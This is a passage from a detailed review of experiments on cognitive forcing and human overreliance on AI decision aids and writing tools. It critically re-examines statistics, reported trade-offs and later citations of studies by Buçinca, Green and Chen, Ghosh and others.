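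Makin and Orban de Xivry use simulated data to show that combining two groups that differ on both measures can create a correlation that does not exist within either group. Buçinca and colleagues do not specify whether the correlations for preference and difficulty included people with no AI. If so, that group may account for much of the result. The correlation for trust does not have this problem, because people in that group had no AI to trust. The text gives the direction and significance of the correlations but not their size, so it is also hard to tell how much the ratings mattered.

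Another correlation fits the idea of a trade-off poorly. People who liked the design they used more were also worse at finding the right ingredient when the AI was right. If they liked the design because it let them accept the AI's advice without effort, they should have done well on those questions. Perhaps the less careful participants also rated more generously.

People who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow it to a wrong ingredient, but they were not significantly more likely to follow it to a right one. This could be because noticing errors lowers trust, or because trust stops people from looking for errors. The experiment can't separate these explanations because people rated their trust only at the end of a block.

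The average ratings are the more direct test of whether forcing is less popular, and they differ clearly only on complexity. The correlations do show that high ratings are a poor guide to how well people catch an AI's mistakes. This matters when a company evaluates a decision aid by asking users whether they like it, but it doesn't show that users have to dislike a design for it to work.

### Need for cognition

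Public health researchers call it "intervention-generated inequality" when a measure helps everybody a little but helps people who are already better off the most. Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing might have this effect. Earlier research had found that people with a high need for cognition tend to benefit more from demanding interfaces, so the team included the four-item questionnaire to check. They split participants at the median score.

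Across simple explainable AI and forcing, the high half chose the right ingredient 67% of the time, compared with 44% for the low half, and made the right full decision 44% of the time, compared with 23%. The next table shows how results changed from simple explainable AI to forcing, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

| Simple explainable AI → forcing | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
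|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: right ingredient | 8% → 29%* | 9% → 26%* |
| AI wrong: followed the AI's ingredient | 77% → 57%* | 50% → 37% |
| AI wrong: right full decision | 2% → 11%* | 3% → 6% |
| Would like to use frequently | 3.75 → 3.44* | 3.73 → 3.86 |
| Trust | 3.89 → 3.56* | 3.93 → 3.93 |
| Difficulty | 2.50 → 2.70 | 3.27 → 2.96 |

Both halves got much better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 points in the high half and 17 in the low half. This measure also provides the best evidence that forcing works at all. The claim that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy thinking depends on the other measures.

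Only the high half improved significantly on the full decision, which also required people to pick the best substitute. The high half seem to have been better at that step. With forcing, they found the right ingredient in 29 of every 100 cases and went on to complete the decision correctly in 11 of those 29, or 38%. The low half found it in 26 of every 100 and completed the decision correctly in 6 of those, or 23%. The AI's explanation could not help with this step because it covered substitutes for the wrong ingredient. So the difference between the halves may have more to do with knowledge of food than with how people respond to forcing.

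Overreliance on the ingredient also fell significantly only in the high half, but that half started from a much higher level, and overreliance fell by the same proportion, 26%, in both halves. Even with forcing, people in the high half followed the AI's wrong ingredient more often than people in the low half did without it. The low half were not better at judging the advice, though. They chose some other wrong ingredient 38% of the time with simple explainable AI, compared with 16% in the high half, and every such mistake lowers measured overreliance. The result therefore need not contradict Shaw and Nave's finding that people with a higher need for cognition were less likely to adopt a chatbot's wrong answers.

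### Why two separate tests are not a comparison

Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing separately in each half of the participants and reported a significant result in one half and a non-significant result in the other. They did not report an interaction test, which compares the size of the benefit in the two groups and is needed to show that forcing helps one more than the other.

Gelman (2005), in *the difference*, explains the problem with two imaginary experiments. One finds an effect of 25 and the other an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The standard error indicates how much an estimate would typically vary by chance, and an effect usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. Only the effect of 25 is significant. The difference between the two effects is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1. A difference that small relative to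 its standard error could easily be chance, though a reader who sees that only one effect is significant may look for a reason why the experiments differ.

On the full decision, forcing added 9 points in the high half of the 2021 sample and 3 in the low half, each with a standard error of about 2.8. By the same calculation, the difference between the halves is 6 points with a standard error of 4, which is not statistically significant. The difference is 4 points with a standard error of 8 for finding the right ingredient, and 7 points with a standard error of 11 for overreliance on the ingredient.

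These results are approximate because the published figures are rounded and the calculation ignores that some people used both types of design. They also don't show that the two halves benefited equally, and the experiment was too small to settle that question. The difference on the full decision could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 14 points, and a 14-point gap would matter a great deal.

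The evidence that the halves differed is stronger for preference than for performance. Preference fell by 0.31 in the high half and rose by 0.13 in the low half. The difference of 0.44 is about 1.7 times its standard error by the same method, and about twice its standard error when calculated from the published test statistics, which account for people having used both types of design. So the people who disliked being forced to think may well have been those who enjoy thinking. Perhaps they felt they were already thinking and found the extra step an obstacle. But this is one borderline result among many comparisons.

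Buçinca and colleagues also report that the high half found forcing significantly more complex. But the averages printed for that comparison (2.64 and 2.95) are the same as those for the whole sample, and they don't fit the high half's reported average of 2.65 across both types of design. They look like a copying error, although the significance test may still be correct.

Researchers very often infer a difference between groups from separate tests of each group. Olivier, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, examined 200 papers whose titles claimed that an effect differed by sex or gender. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested males and females separately and treated a significant result in only one sex as a difference between the sexes. Another 18 papers included a proper comparison that contradicted the title. Only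 48 had appropriate evidence for their titles' claims. Buçinca and colleagues' claim is a less prominent part of their paper, and they had planned to look at need for cognition from the start, but the claim still needs the missing test of the difference between groups.

### How the result grew in later summaries

Some of the overstatement began in the paper itself. In the abstract, Buçinca and colleagues write that the designs that reduced overreliance most got the worst ratings. This implies a ranking of individual designs, but they found no significant differences in performance or ratings within either type of design. They are more careful in the discussion, where they describe what "appears to be a trade-off". On need for cognition, they write at one point that forcing "might produce" inequalities, but in the conclusion they state without qualification that people with a high need for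 cognition benefited disproportionately.

Later writers mostly repeated the stronger versions. The 2021 participants did not rate the judgement-first design significantly lower than any other design with AI, and their average preference for forcing was above neutral. Yet *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) says they disliked having to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation. The Communications of the ACM news article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* also reports that participants disliked the interventions, and attributes this to Buçinca. It adds that people already inclined to reason benefited most, but omits that the less inclined half also improved at finding the right ingredient.

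Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, depart further from the original study. They write that users in 2021 had to consider explicitly why the AI's suggestion might be wrong, but none of the three forcing designs included that step. They also describe the most effective designs as "often perceived as frustrating, complex, or cumbersome". The 2021 questionnaire did not ask about frustration, and complexity was the only one of the four ratings on which forcing did significantly worse. Finally, they write that stricter forcing improved the quality of decisions, which was true when the AI was wrong but not across all the questions.

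These are short passages in papers about other things, and they don't affect those papers' new experiments. They matter because a designer who reads only the summaries would expect forcing to improve decisions overall and annoy users, but the 2021 averages show no overall improvement and little sign of annoyance.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about protecting people from manipulation by chatbots, gives a more careful summary. According to the paper, forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in "single-shot decision tasks" (decisions people make once, without a continuing conversation), and the effects depend on the setting.

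### The researchers' own limits and replies

Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single task with little at stake. They have "some confidence" that the results will apply more widely, because experts making critical decisions also rely on mental shortcuts and make predictable errors. This is a reasonable argument that experts have the same problem, but a less convincing one that the same remedy will work, since a doctor's shortcuts come from years of practice and the online participants had probably never done the meal task.

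Forcing reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it, and people with AI still did worse than the AI alone. The researchers also worry that users may avoid systems that seem harder to use. They propose adaptive forcing, which would interrupt people only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

Many studies of explanations use proxy tasks, in which people predict what an AI will recommend instead of making a decision themselves. Buçinca and colleagues argue that such tasks make people pay attention to the AI, much as a strong forcing step would. Explanations may therefore look more useful in those studies than they are when people make real decisions.

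In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) repeat that people with a high need for cognition benefit more from forcing, citing the 2021 experiment. But they now doubt that thinking harder has to be unpleasant. In their new experiments, people chose exercises for fictional clients, and participants with a low need for cognition who enjoyed the task more also learned more. This is another correlation, and it concerns learning rather than rejecting wrong advice, so it does not directly test the trade-off from 2021. It does show that the link between enjoyment and performance can be positive.

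Their new data suggest that on-demand advice might also reduce overreliance for a simpler reason, which is that people can't follow advice they haven't seen. When people had to click to see the AI's suggestion, those with a low need for cognition did so only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. If the 2021 participants behaved the same way, some of the benefit of the on-demand design came from people working without the AI, who were much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

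The 2026 paper also qualifies the theory behind forcing. In its second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more, but also overrelied more, when they saw only an explanation than when they saw a recommendation as well. The learning suggests that they had thought about what they read. The explanations for wrong suggestions were true but irrelevant. For example, one said that running makes the most of a person's capacity for intense exercise, when the client wanted to become more flexible. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues conclude that some people overrely because they engage with an explanation and find it plausible. A step that makes people think would not prevent this kind of overreliance.

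## Later experiments with decision aids: timing and withheld information

The 2021 experiment was too small to show whether overreliance falls most when people must answer first, wait for the advice or click to see it. Other laboratory studies change one thing at a time, either when people see the advice or how much of it they see. Their participants were mostly members of the public doing short tasks with known answers. Buçinca and colleagues drew on two of the timing studies, both from 2019.

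### Predicting before seeing the algorithm

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) compared several ways of showing people an algorithm's risk estimate. Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk read short profiles of real people. In one setting, 1,156 participants estimated how likely a defendant was to be rearrested or miss a court date if released before trial. In the other, 732 estimated how likely a borrower was to default on a loan. Each person judged 40 cases on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Some saw the algorithm's estimate together with the profile, some saw it only after giving their own estimate and could then revise, and some never saw it.

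The researchers knew how every case had turned out, so they could score each estimate as

score = 1 − (*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the estimate and *y* is 1 if the bad outcome happened and 0 if it did not. An estimate of 30% for a borrower who repaid scores 0.91. Participants with higher scores earned a larger bonus.

| Average score | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
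| Advice shown at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judgement-first: first estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Judgement-first: final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering 30% every time (calculated) | 0.781 | 0.806 |

People who judged first got the best final scores of any group in both settings. Their lead over people who saw the advice immediately was small but statistically significant (p = .041 for pretrial cases and .019 for loans). On pretrial cases, seeing the advice immediately closed 46% of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm, while judging first closed 60%. On loans, the figures were 68% and 82%.

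The effect sizes were d = .03 and d = .05, much smaller than the d = .36 for overreliance in the 2021 experiment. But Green and Chen seem to have divided the difference by the spread of scores for single predictions, which depend heavily on luck. A sensible estimate of 30% scores 0.91 or 0.51, depending on what the borrower does. A person's average over 40 cases varies much less, so the same difference would give a larger d if calculated per person. The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because they seem to come from tests that treat every prediction as independent. The designs came out in nearly the same order in both settings, which is some reassurance.

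Most of the improvement in the judgement-first group was already present in people's first estimates, before they saw the advice on a case. These estimates were much better than those of people with no algorithm, although both groups had only the profile in front of them. Green and Chen suggest that advice on earlier cases had trained the judgement-first group. The group's first estimates improved over the 40 pretrial cases, and on loans they improved sharply after the first case.

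Participants may simply have learned to give lower estimates. Unaided participants scored about 0.75, the score for answering 50% every time. Bad outcomes happened in 32.3% of the pretrial cases and 26.0% of the loans, so always answering 30% without reading any profiles would have scored 0.781 and 0.806, respectively. Those scores are better than those of participants who saw the advice at once, and the pretrial score is almost as good as that of participants who judged first. A participant who noticed that the algorithm's figures were mostly well below 50% could therefore have improved a lot without thinking any harder about a particular defendant.

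The results of the group that got feedback fit this reading. Green and Chen told these people each case's outcome right after they estimated its risk. An outcome either happens or doesn't, and after the first one many people moved their estimates towards 0% and 100%. Their scores were 0.751 and 0.779, clearly below those of people who got the same advice without feedback. Shaw and Nave got the opposite result when they combined feedback with pay. Feedback could confirm the right answer to their puzzles, but a defendant's rearrest doesn't show that 30% was a bad estimate of the risk.

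Judging first did not help people tell good advice from bad. Participants who judged first gave the algorithm no more weight when its estimate scored well than when it scored badly. Each participant saw a different set of cases, so the algorithm was more accurate for some than for others. People in the judgement-first group tended to rate it as less accurate when it had done better. This was a harder test than the meal task, because nothing in a defendant's profile reveals that an estimate is wrong, whereas a user can see rice that the AI has missed.

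Judging first seemed to do most for racial bias. The profiles of defendants stated their race, which the algorithm did not use. Green and Chen measured its influence on each prediction as

influence = (*p* − *b*)/(*r* − *b*),

where *p* is the person's final estimate, *r* is the algorithm's and *b* is an estimate made without it. When the algorithm's estimate was the higher one, people who saw it at once moved halfway towards it for black defendants (0.50) but only slightly for white defendants (0.12). Judging first reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.07.

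Some of that reduction may come from how Green and Chen calculated *b*. In the judgement-first group, it was the person's own first estimate, while in the other groups it was the average estimate of people who had no algorithm. If someone in the judgement-first group viewed black defendants more harshly from the start, that was already part of the first estimate, so the formula doesn't count it. Green and Chen also compared final estimates directly with the algorithm's, which avoids this problem, and the judgement-first group still had an advantage. People who saw the advice at once adjusted it upwards for black defendants relative to white defendants by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points in the judgement-first group.

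Green and Chen did not measure overreliance or underreliance in the usual sense, since an estimate of 30% is neither right nor wrong. They asked people how much they had enjoyed the experiment but reported the ratings by setting, so it is unclear whether judging first was less popular. They did not include time as an outcome. Some people in the other groups said they had formed their own view before looking at the algorithm's estimate. If many did so, the comparison understates the effect of judging first.

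### Practising alone before using an AI

An easier way to get an independent judgement would be to have people practise the task alone before giving them the AI. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tried this in the third of three experiments. They showed 197 people images of fictitious tissue samples, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample was diseased if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half the rule was reversed. The simulated AI was always wrong about samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, and always right about the rest.

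Everyone classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, in one order or the other. Ten samples in each set were of the type the AI got wrong. The table gives the share of those samples that people misclassified.

| | First 40 samples | Next 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Alone first, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |
| With the AI first, then alone | 37% | 33% |

Practising alone gave no measurable protection. People using the AI misclassified 37% of these samples whether or not they had practised. With groups of this size, practice could still have raised or lowered the true rate by about 11 percentage points, but the result gives no reason to expect a benefit.

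The same people had just classified 93% of such samples correctly by themselves, so inability can't explain these errors. They also didn't all think the AI was reliable, since 81% of participants said they had noticed it making mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit account also has trouble explaining the result, because it implies that people will check when checking is easy, and here it took one look at the image. The result looks more like a habit of reading the label instead of the sample, which a forcing step is supposed to interrupt.

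But participants may also have reasonably concluded that the real threshold was lower than the instructions said. The AI seemed competent and always made the same mistake, calling slightly pale samples diseased, and nobody told participants the right answers. Vicente and Matute consider a similar explanation, that people learned a new criterion from the AI. This would explain why the group that had the AI first still made the AI's mistake in 33% of cases when they later worked without it.

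Five samples in the unaided set contained equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. People who had already used the AI classified 3.72 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.65 for people who had not used it yet (d = .61). Vicente and Matute found no clear decline in errors as those who had already used the AI worked through the unaided samples. Their errors should have declined if they had just been slow to start paying attention again.

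In their second experiment, with 199 people, the bias persisted less strongly. People who used the AI misclassified 35% of the misleading samples while they had it and 18% after it was removed. People who had worked alone throughout misclassified 5% at that later stage.

These results matter for the judgement-first design, which Vicente and Matute did not test. The design is meant to get an independent answer from the user, but after a few dozen cases her answer is no longer fully independent, because she has learned from the AI, as Green and Chen's participants did. Their algorithm was better than they were, so its influence improved their first estimates. An AI with a consistent bias could make first answers worse, and a user who had picked up that bias would see no disagreement that might make her stop and think. The newer ratios for measuring reliance would not show the problem either,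 because they leave out cases in which the person agreed with the AI from the start.

Vicente and Matute measured errors but did not compare time or ease of use. People made almost no mistakes on the samples that the AI got right, so underreliance was close to zero. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who made more of the AI's errors rated it as more helpful (r = .54) and more accurate (r = .56), similar to a correlation in the 2021 experiment. Both correlations were close to zero in the third experiment, so it is unclear how dependable the link between trust and overreliance is.

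### How often people give up a right answer

Buçinca and colleagues did not report how many people in their judgement-first design started with the right answer and then abandoned it. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) gives the figures needed to calculate this for a similar task. In that study, 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. They answered each question first alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and finally with one of six kinds of additional support. The AI was right on 77.5% of the questions. The table compares people's answers before and after the AI's help.

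| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first, stayed right | 1,131 | 109 |
| Right at first, changed to wrong | 62 | 94 |
| Wrong at first, changed to right | 200 | 19 |
| Wrong at first, stayed wrong | 281 | 264 |

When people had committed to a correct answer and the AI was wrong, they still gave up their answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%), so relative self-reliance was 54%. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected it in 200 of 481 cases, so relative AI reliance was 42%.

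These participants also rejected a great deal of correct advice, and their accuracy rose only from 64.6% to 67.5%. They would have scored ten points higher by accepting every suggestion. In this task, people stuck with a wrong answer when the AI was right far more often (281 times) than they gave up a right answer when it was wrong (94 times), although Chen and colleagues emphasize overreliance.

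No group saw the advice immediately, so the figures can't show how many more right answers people would have lost if they hadn't answered first. They do show that a lot of overreliance remains even when people answer first. A person who sees the AI contradict her first answer may well side with the AI.

### Slowing the algorithm down

The delay design is based on research by Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), who found in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* that people assessed an algorithm's accuracy better when it took longer to respond. Assessing accuracy is slightly different from rejecting wrong advice. They argue that fast responses are a sensible goal for a word processor but perhaps not for an algorithm that helps someone decide about parole.

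A user may learn that an AI is right 75% of the time and still not know which quarter of its suggestions to reject. According to the cost-benefit formula, a user who is less accurate than the AI would then do best to accept every suggestion. Better assessments of an AI's accuracy are useful, for instance when an organization is deciding whether to use it, but they don't necessarily reduce overreliance.

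Efendić and colleagues (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people considered an algorithm's predictions less accurate, and relied on them less, when they came slowly. The researchers suggest that people see prediction as difficult for humans but easy for algorithms, so they take a human's slowness as a sign of worthwhile effort but give an algorithm no credit for taking longer.

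A delay might therefore reduce overreliance without making anyone think harder about the case. This could have happened in the 2021 study, where participants were told that the AI was processing the image during the 30-second wait. Anyone who took this to mean that the AI was struggling would have had a reason to distrust its suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. That distrust would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

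A fairly simple experiment could separate these effects. One group would read that the AI was still working, and another that its answer was ready but would stay hidden for 30 seconds to give them time to look at the photograph. If both groups got better at catching wrong suggestions, the time itself would be helping. If only the first group rejected more suggestions, and rejected right and wrong ones alike, the wait would be making the AI seem less reliable.

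*Worth the Wait?* (2026), a paper on chatbot response times, cites decades of research in which long or unpredictable delays slowed people down and frustrated them. In controlled experiments with web pages, longer delays worsened users' performance and attitudes. During a forced wait, a user may just as easily look at her phone as think about her decision.

### Showing more of the advice can make it more persuasive

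Whether to withhold information, as the on-demand design does, depends on what people do with it when they have it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, using a preregistered experiment in which 240 people evaluated the prices of used cars. The AI based its advice on photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs and the specifications separately. Half of each group also got a written explanation.

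Mishra and colleagues expected the separate conclusions to be most useful when they conflicted. If the photographs and the specifications lead to different conclusions, a careful user has a reason to examine the car herself.

Showing the separate conclusions affected decisions only when the conclusions agreed. People then followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. The written explanations had a similar effect. The measured improvement in appropriate reliance from showing the separate conclusions fell just short of statistical significance.

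The explanations improved accuracy, but they may have done so without helping people spot the AI's errors. The AI was right 75% of the time. In a yes-or-no decision, following its advice one percentage point more often, whether the advice is right or wrong, raises accuracy by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 percentage points. Persuading people to follow a fairly good AI therefore improves their accuracy on average, but lowers it when the AI is wrong.

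Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its two conclusions agreed or not. This let them isolate the effect of agreement, but it also made agreement uninformative, though it is often a useful cue in real life, and participants had no way of knowing this. If an AI's errors cluster where its sources conflict, as many engineers assume, it would be sensible to rely on it more when its conclusions agree. It is more worrying that participants did not respond to disagreement, because that is when such an AI would most need checking.

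Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict itself. This would remove the persuasive display of agreement. However, users would probably soon learn that the conclusions agree whenever they aren't shown, and knowing this might persuade them just as much as seeing the agreement. An experiment would have to run long enough for users to notice the pattern.

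### Leaving out the answer

A system can also withhold its recommendation and give people only the reasoning. Gajos and Mamykina tested this in 2022, in three experiments on nutrition decisions, to see whether people engaged with an AI's help deeply enough to learn from it. In the first experiment, people who saw a recommendation and an explanation made better decisions than people without help, but they learned nothing they could use later. The result was the same in the second, where people chose before seeing the recommendation and explanation. In the third, people who got only an explanation and had to work out the answer from it made better decisions and also learned.

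The second of these experiments casts doubt on the hope, held by supporters of the judgement-first design, that giving a first answer will make people curious about the explanation. If participants had read the explanations closely, they should have learned something about nutrition. Green and Chen did see first estimates improve, but learning that most risks are below 50% takes far less attention than learning what different foods contain.

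Giving people an explanation without a recommendation doesn't guarantee good judgement. In the exercise-plan experiments by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, explanations alone increased overreliance among some people. Gajos and Mamykina measured decision quality and learning, rather than how people respond when an explanation supports a wrong choice.

In a 2023 study by Danry and colleagues, 204 people judged whether the reasoning in controversial statements was logically valid. For some participants, the AI phrased its explanation as a question and left them to draw the conclusion. They recognized flawed statements better than people who got ordinary explanations or no help. Because the AI was always correct, the study shows that questions can help people take in good advice, but it provides no evidence about overreliance.

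In Chen and colleagues' diabetes experiment, where the AI was sometimes wrong, one group received the AI's suggestions with added questions that prompted them to reflect on those suggestions. Their accuracy did not change significantly (p = .302), nor did that of a group who stated how confident they were in their own answers (p = .674). But each group had only 18 people, and a before-and-after comparison of that size can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.7 or more. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Chen and colleagues suggest in their abstract that the extra effort these two designs required may have lowered performance, but the tests give little support for that.

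The rest of the comparison is harder to use because the results for explanations are inconsistent. According to the abstract, text explanations significantly improved accuracy. In the results section, visual explanations significantly improved accuracy (p = .018), but they appear again among the designs that did not help (p = .673). The second entry has the information score given for text explanations elsewhere in the paper, so it is probably a mislabelled result for text. If so, the abstract has text and visual explanations the wrong way round. Showing the AI's confidence improved accuracy in both versions (p = .004).

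Chen and colleagues also count a display of the AI's confidence and a chart of its past performance as cognitive forcing. Neither interrupts the user or requires her to do anything. Under the definition used for the 2021 designs, they only provide information, so their success is not evidence for forcing. Counting every study labeled "forcing" could therefore give a misleading total.

### Reviews and meta-analyses

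Pooling results across experiments would help with small samples like these, but the broad reviews address related questions. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions improved it in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. The interventions were of many kinds, including explanations. The count also does not distinguish small experiments that missed a real effect from large ones that ruled it out. Still, five harmful results are too many for designers to assume that a well-meant addition to an interface will do no harm.

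Mishra and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. In one, AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations gave no further benefit. In the other, which covered 106 experiments, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Both results support the case for trying something other than explanations, but neither is an estimate of the effect of cognitive forcing.

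A meta-analysis of forcing would have to combine different outcomes. Green and Chen scored probabilities, Vicente and Matute counted errors on one type of misleading sample, Park and colleagues looked at how well people assessed the algorithm, and Gajos and Mamykina tested learning. Converting these to a common effect size would average results that answer different questions. Even the values of d are not comparable when some researchers calculate them across individual predictions and others across people.

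In most experiments on appropriate reliance, everyone gives a first answer before seeing the AI's advice, so there is no comparison group to show the effect of judging first. To settle the matter, an experiment would need to randomly assign people to judge first or see the advice at once, include enough wrong suggestions, and report results separately for right and wrong advice. It would also need to record the judgement-first group's initial answers. Green and Chen came closest, but their results can't be separated by whether the advice was right or wrong.

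## Experiments with chatbots and AI writing tools

The decision aids in the earlier experiments gave one answer at a time, which a person could compare with her own. Chatbots and writing tools often produce much more. Someone who asks for a report on 900 words of customer reviews gets several paragraphs, sometimes with a plan of the steps the AI took. To commit to her own answer first, she would have to write the whole report herself. Checking the draft also takes longer, because she has to compare it with the reviews, and a mostly sound draft can still contain an error. In a conversation, bad advice can come up at any point among many helpful replies.

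Overreliance is also harder to measure in writing tasks. According to *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), students who write with AI have no single recommendation to accept or reject, and nothing marks the text as right or wrong. Copying from the AI is not necessarily a mistake, either. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) uses a separate term, "adoption", for how closely a person's text matches the AI's in wording, structure, meaning and sentiment. In its experiment with 47 people, those who saw a complete AI answer wrote texts that resembled it more. But the researchers had checked the AI's suggestions for accuracy, so the resemblance did not show that anyone had accepted wrong advice.

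Researchers can measure overreliance in a long text only if they know where the AI went wrong, and the simplest way to know is to plant the errors. Many studies of writing tools instead measure how hard people work, how much they remember, or how much they feel the text is their own. A design could improve memory and ownership without helping people catch errors.

### Errors planted in the AI's plan

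Ghosh and colleagues planted errors in plans, the lists of steps that some AI tools show before or alongside a draft. Before reading 500 words of output, a user can check the plan to see whether the AI has understood the task.

They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft prepared in advance. The first task, a short library notice, was a warm-up. Its plan had no errors, and neither did the plan for a persuasive essay. The plan for analysing product reviews included a wrong step, the plan for reorganizing council minutes left out a necessary step, and the plan for summarizing a news article included irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, including any errors.

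Participants read the plan and the draft and rated how ready they were for use. The next step depended on their group.

| Group | People | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60 | Clicked "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Chose at least one step of the plan and named an assumption the AI had made there |
| What-if | 50 | Chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed |
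| Both | 59 | Answered the assumptions prompt, then the what-if prompt |

Participants then rated the output again and wrote feedback for the AI. Ghosh and colleagues compared this feedback with the planted errors and counted a person as overrelying if they accepted a faulty plan or draft, which is overreliance in the strict sense.

Unlike the 2021 forcing designs, these prompts came after people had seen all of the AI's output. The comparison group also had to do more than an ordinary chatbot user, rating the output twice and writing feedback that could earn a bonus if it was high quality. This gave them good reason to look for errors even without a prompt, which may have made the prompts seem less useful than they would be elsewhere.

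Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt, a significant difference (p = .008). The effect size was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), which for groups of this size means a gap of no more than about 20 percentage points. No other two groups differed significantly. The assumptions prompt did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with no prompt, although Ghosh and colleagues write in their abstract that it "most effectively reduced overreliance". It did significantly better only than the what-if prompt, and part of that gap may have arisen because the what-if prompt slightly increased overreliance. The p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the test seems to have treated 285 decisions by 95 people as independent.

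Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a model of accuracy across all five tasks that allows for repeated judgements by the same person. Its results seem to contradict the rest of the paper. The adjusted accuracy is 33% with the assumptions prompt, 42% with both prompts, 52% with no prompt and 58% with the what-if prompt, the reverse of the order in the raw results. The model also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, although they did worse on those tasks in the raw results.

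The researchers most likely coded wrong judgements as right ones by accident when they fitted the model. If so, accuracy was 67% with the assumptions prompt and 48% with no prompt, and the prompt helped substantially (odds ratio 0.45 for a wrong judgement, p = .002). If the coding is correct, the prompt made judgements much less accurate. The appendix doesn't resolve this, and it also gives p = .33 for what should be the same comparison. The assumptions prompt looks promising, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the abstract.

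It is also unclear why the assumptions prompt would work. Ghosh and colleagues argue that looking for assumptions suits plans because every step depends on some. But people who answered this prompt could choose from options that GPT-4o had written for each step, whereas the what-if prompt was a fixed template. The options gave people specific information about the plan, which might have drawn their attention to errors. A fairer comparison would make both prompts equally specific, or have people name the assumptions without options.

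### Effort, traits and the interviews

Average scores on the NASA Task Load Index, which measures perceived workload, did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = .39). However, people found the assumptions prompt less mentally demanding than the two prompts together, though not significantly less demanding than the what-if prompt alone.

Ghosh and colleagues report that users thought the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, even though it worked less well. The ratings don't support this, because the difference was not significant. Users rated the combination of the two prompts as significantly more helpful than either alone, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance, so what people found helpful did not fully match what helped them. But people favoured the design that required the most effort, which is the opposite of the usual summary of the 2021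 experiment.

The researchers also interviewed 12 other people, who tried three conditions: no prompt, the assumptions prompt and the what-if prompt. Six people preferred the assumptions prompt overall, four preferred the what-if prompt and one preferred no prompt. Seven thought the assumptions prompt best supported critical thinking, and five chose the what-if prompt. For everyday tools, five wanted the assumptions prompt, three the what-if prompt, two both and two neither.

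Participants' accounts suggest that a prompt can help by giving people somewhere to start. One participant had skimmed the report on product reviews and wasn't sure how to begin checking it. When prompted for an assumption, the participant went back to one step of the plan and saw that it depended on the AI having information that was not in the source. Before the prompts appeared, five of the 12 participants had concentrated on the draft, and only four had started with the plan. The prompts led people back to both the plan and the source material. But another participant said the what-if prompt "interrupted my thought process". All the participants repeated the same two tasks with each design, so they already knew the material when they tried the second and third designs.

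Ghosh and colleagues measured need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view. Unexpectedly, more open-minded people were less likely to change their rating of the output after the prompt (odds ratio 0.60), as were people more familiar with generative AI (0.70). Perhaps they had examined the plan properly the first time. The printed results also show that more open-minded people judged the output less accurately, but correcting the suspected coding error would reverse this finding, which is more plausible.

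Need for cognition had no significant effect on accuracy (p = .07). More importantly, Ghosh and colleagues ran the interaction test that was missing from the 2021 experiment. Letting the effect of the prompts vary with people's traits did not significantly improve their model of accuracy (p = .27), and a coding reversal would not change that result. About 50 people per group may have been too few to detect a moderate difference, but the result does not support the claim that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy thinking.

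### Requiring a written reply

Some writing tools divide a long text into smaller decisions, such as suggested edits that the writer accepts or rejects one at a time. This makes overreliance measurable again. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which students had to write a justification for adopting an AI's revisions. The requirement made them better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, rather than just warier of the AI. But some students engaged only superficially, and gaps in their subject knowledge limited how well they could judge the suggestions.

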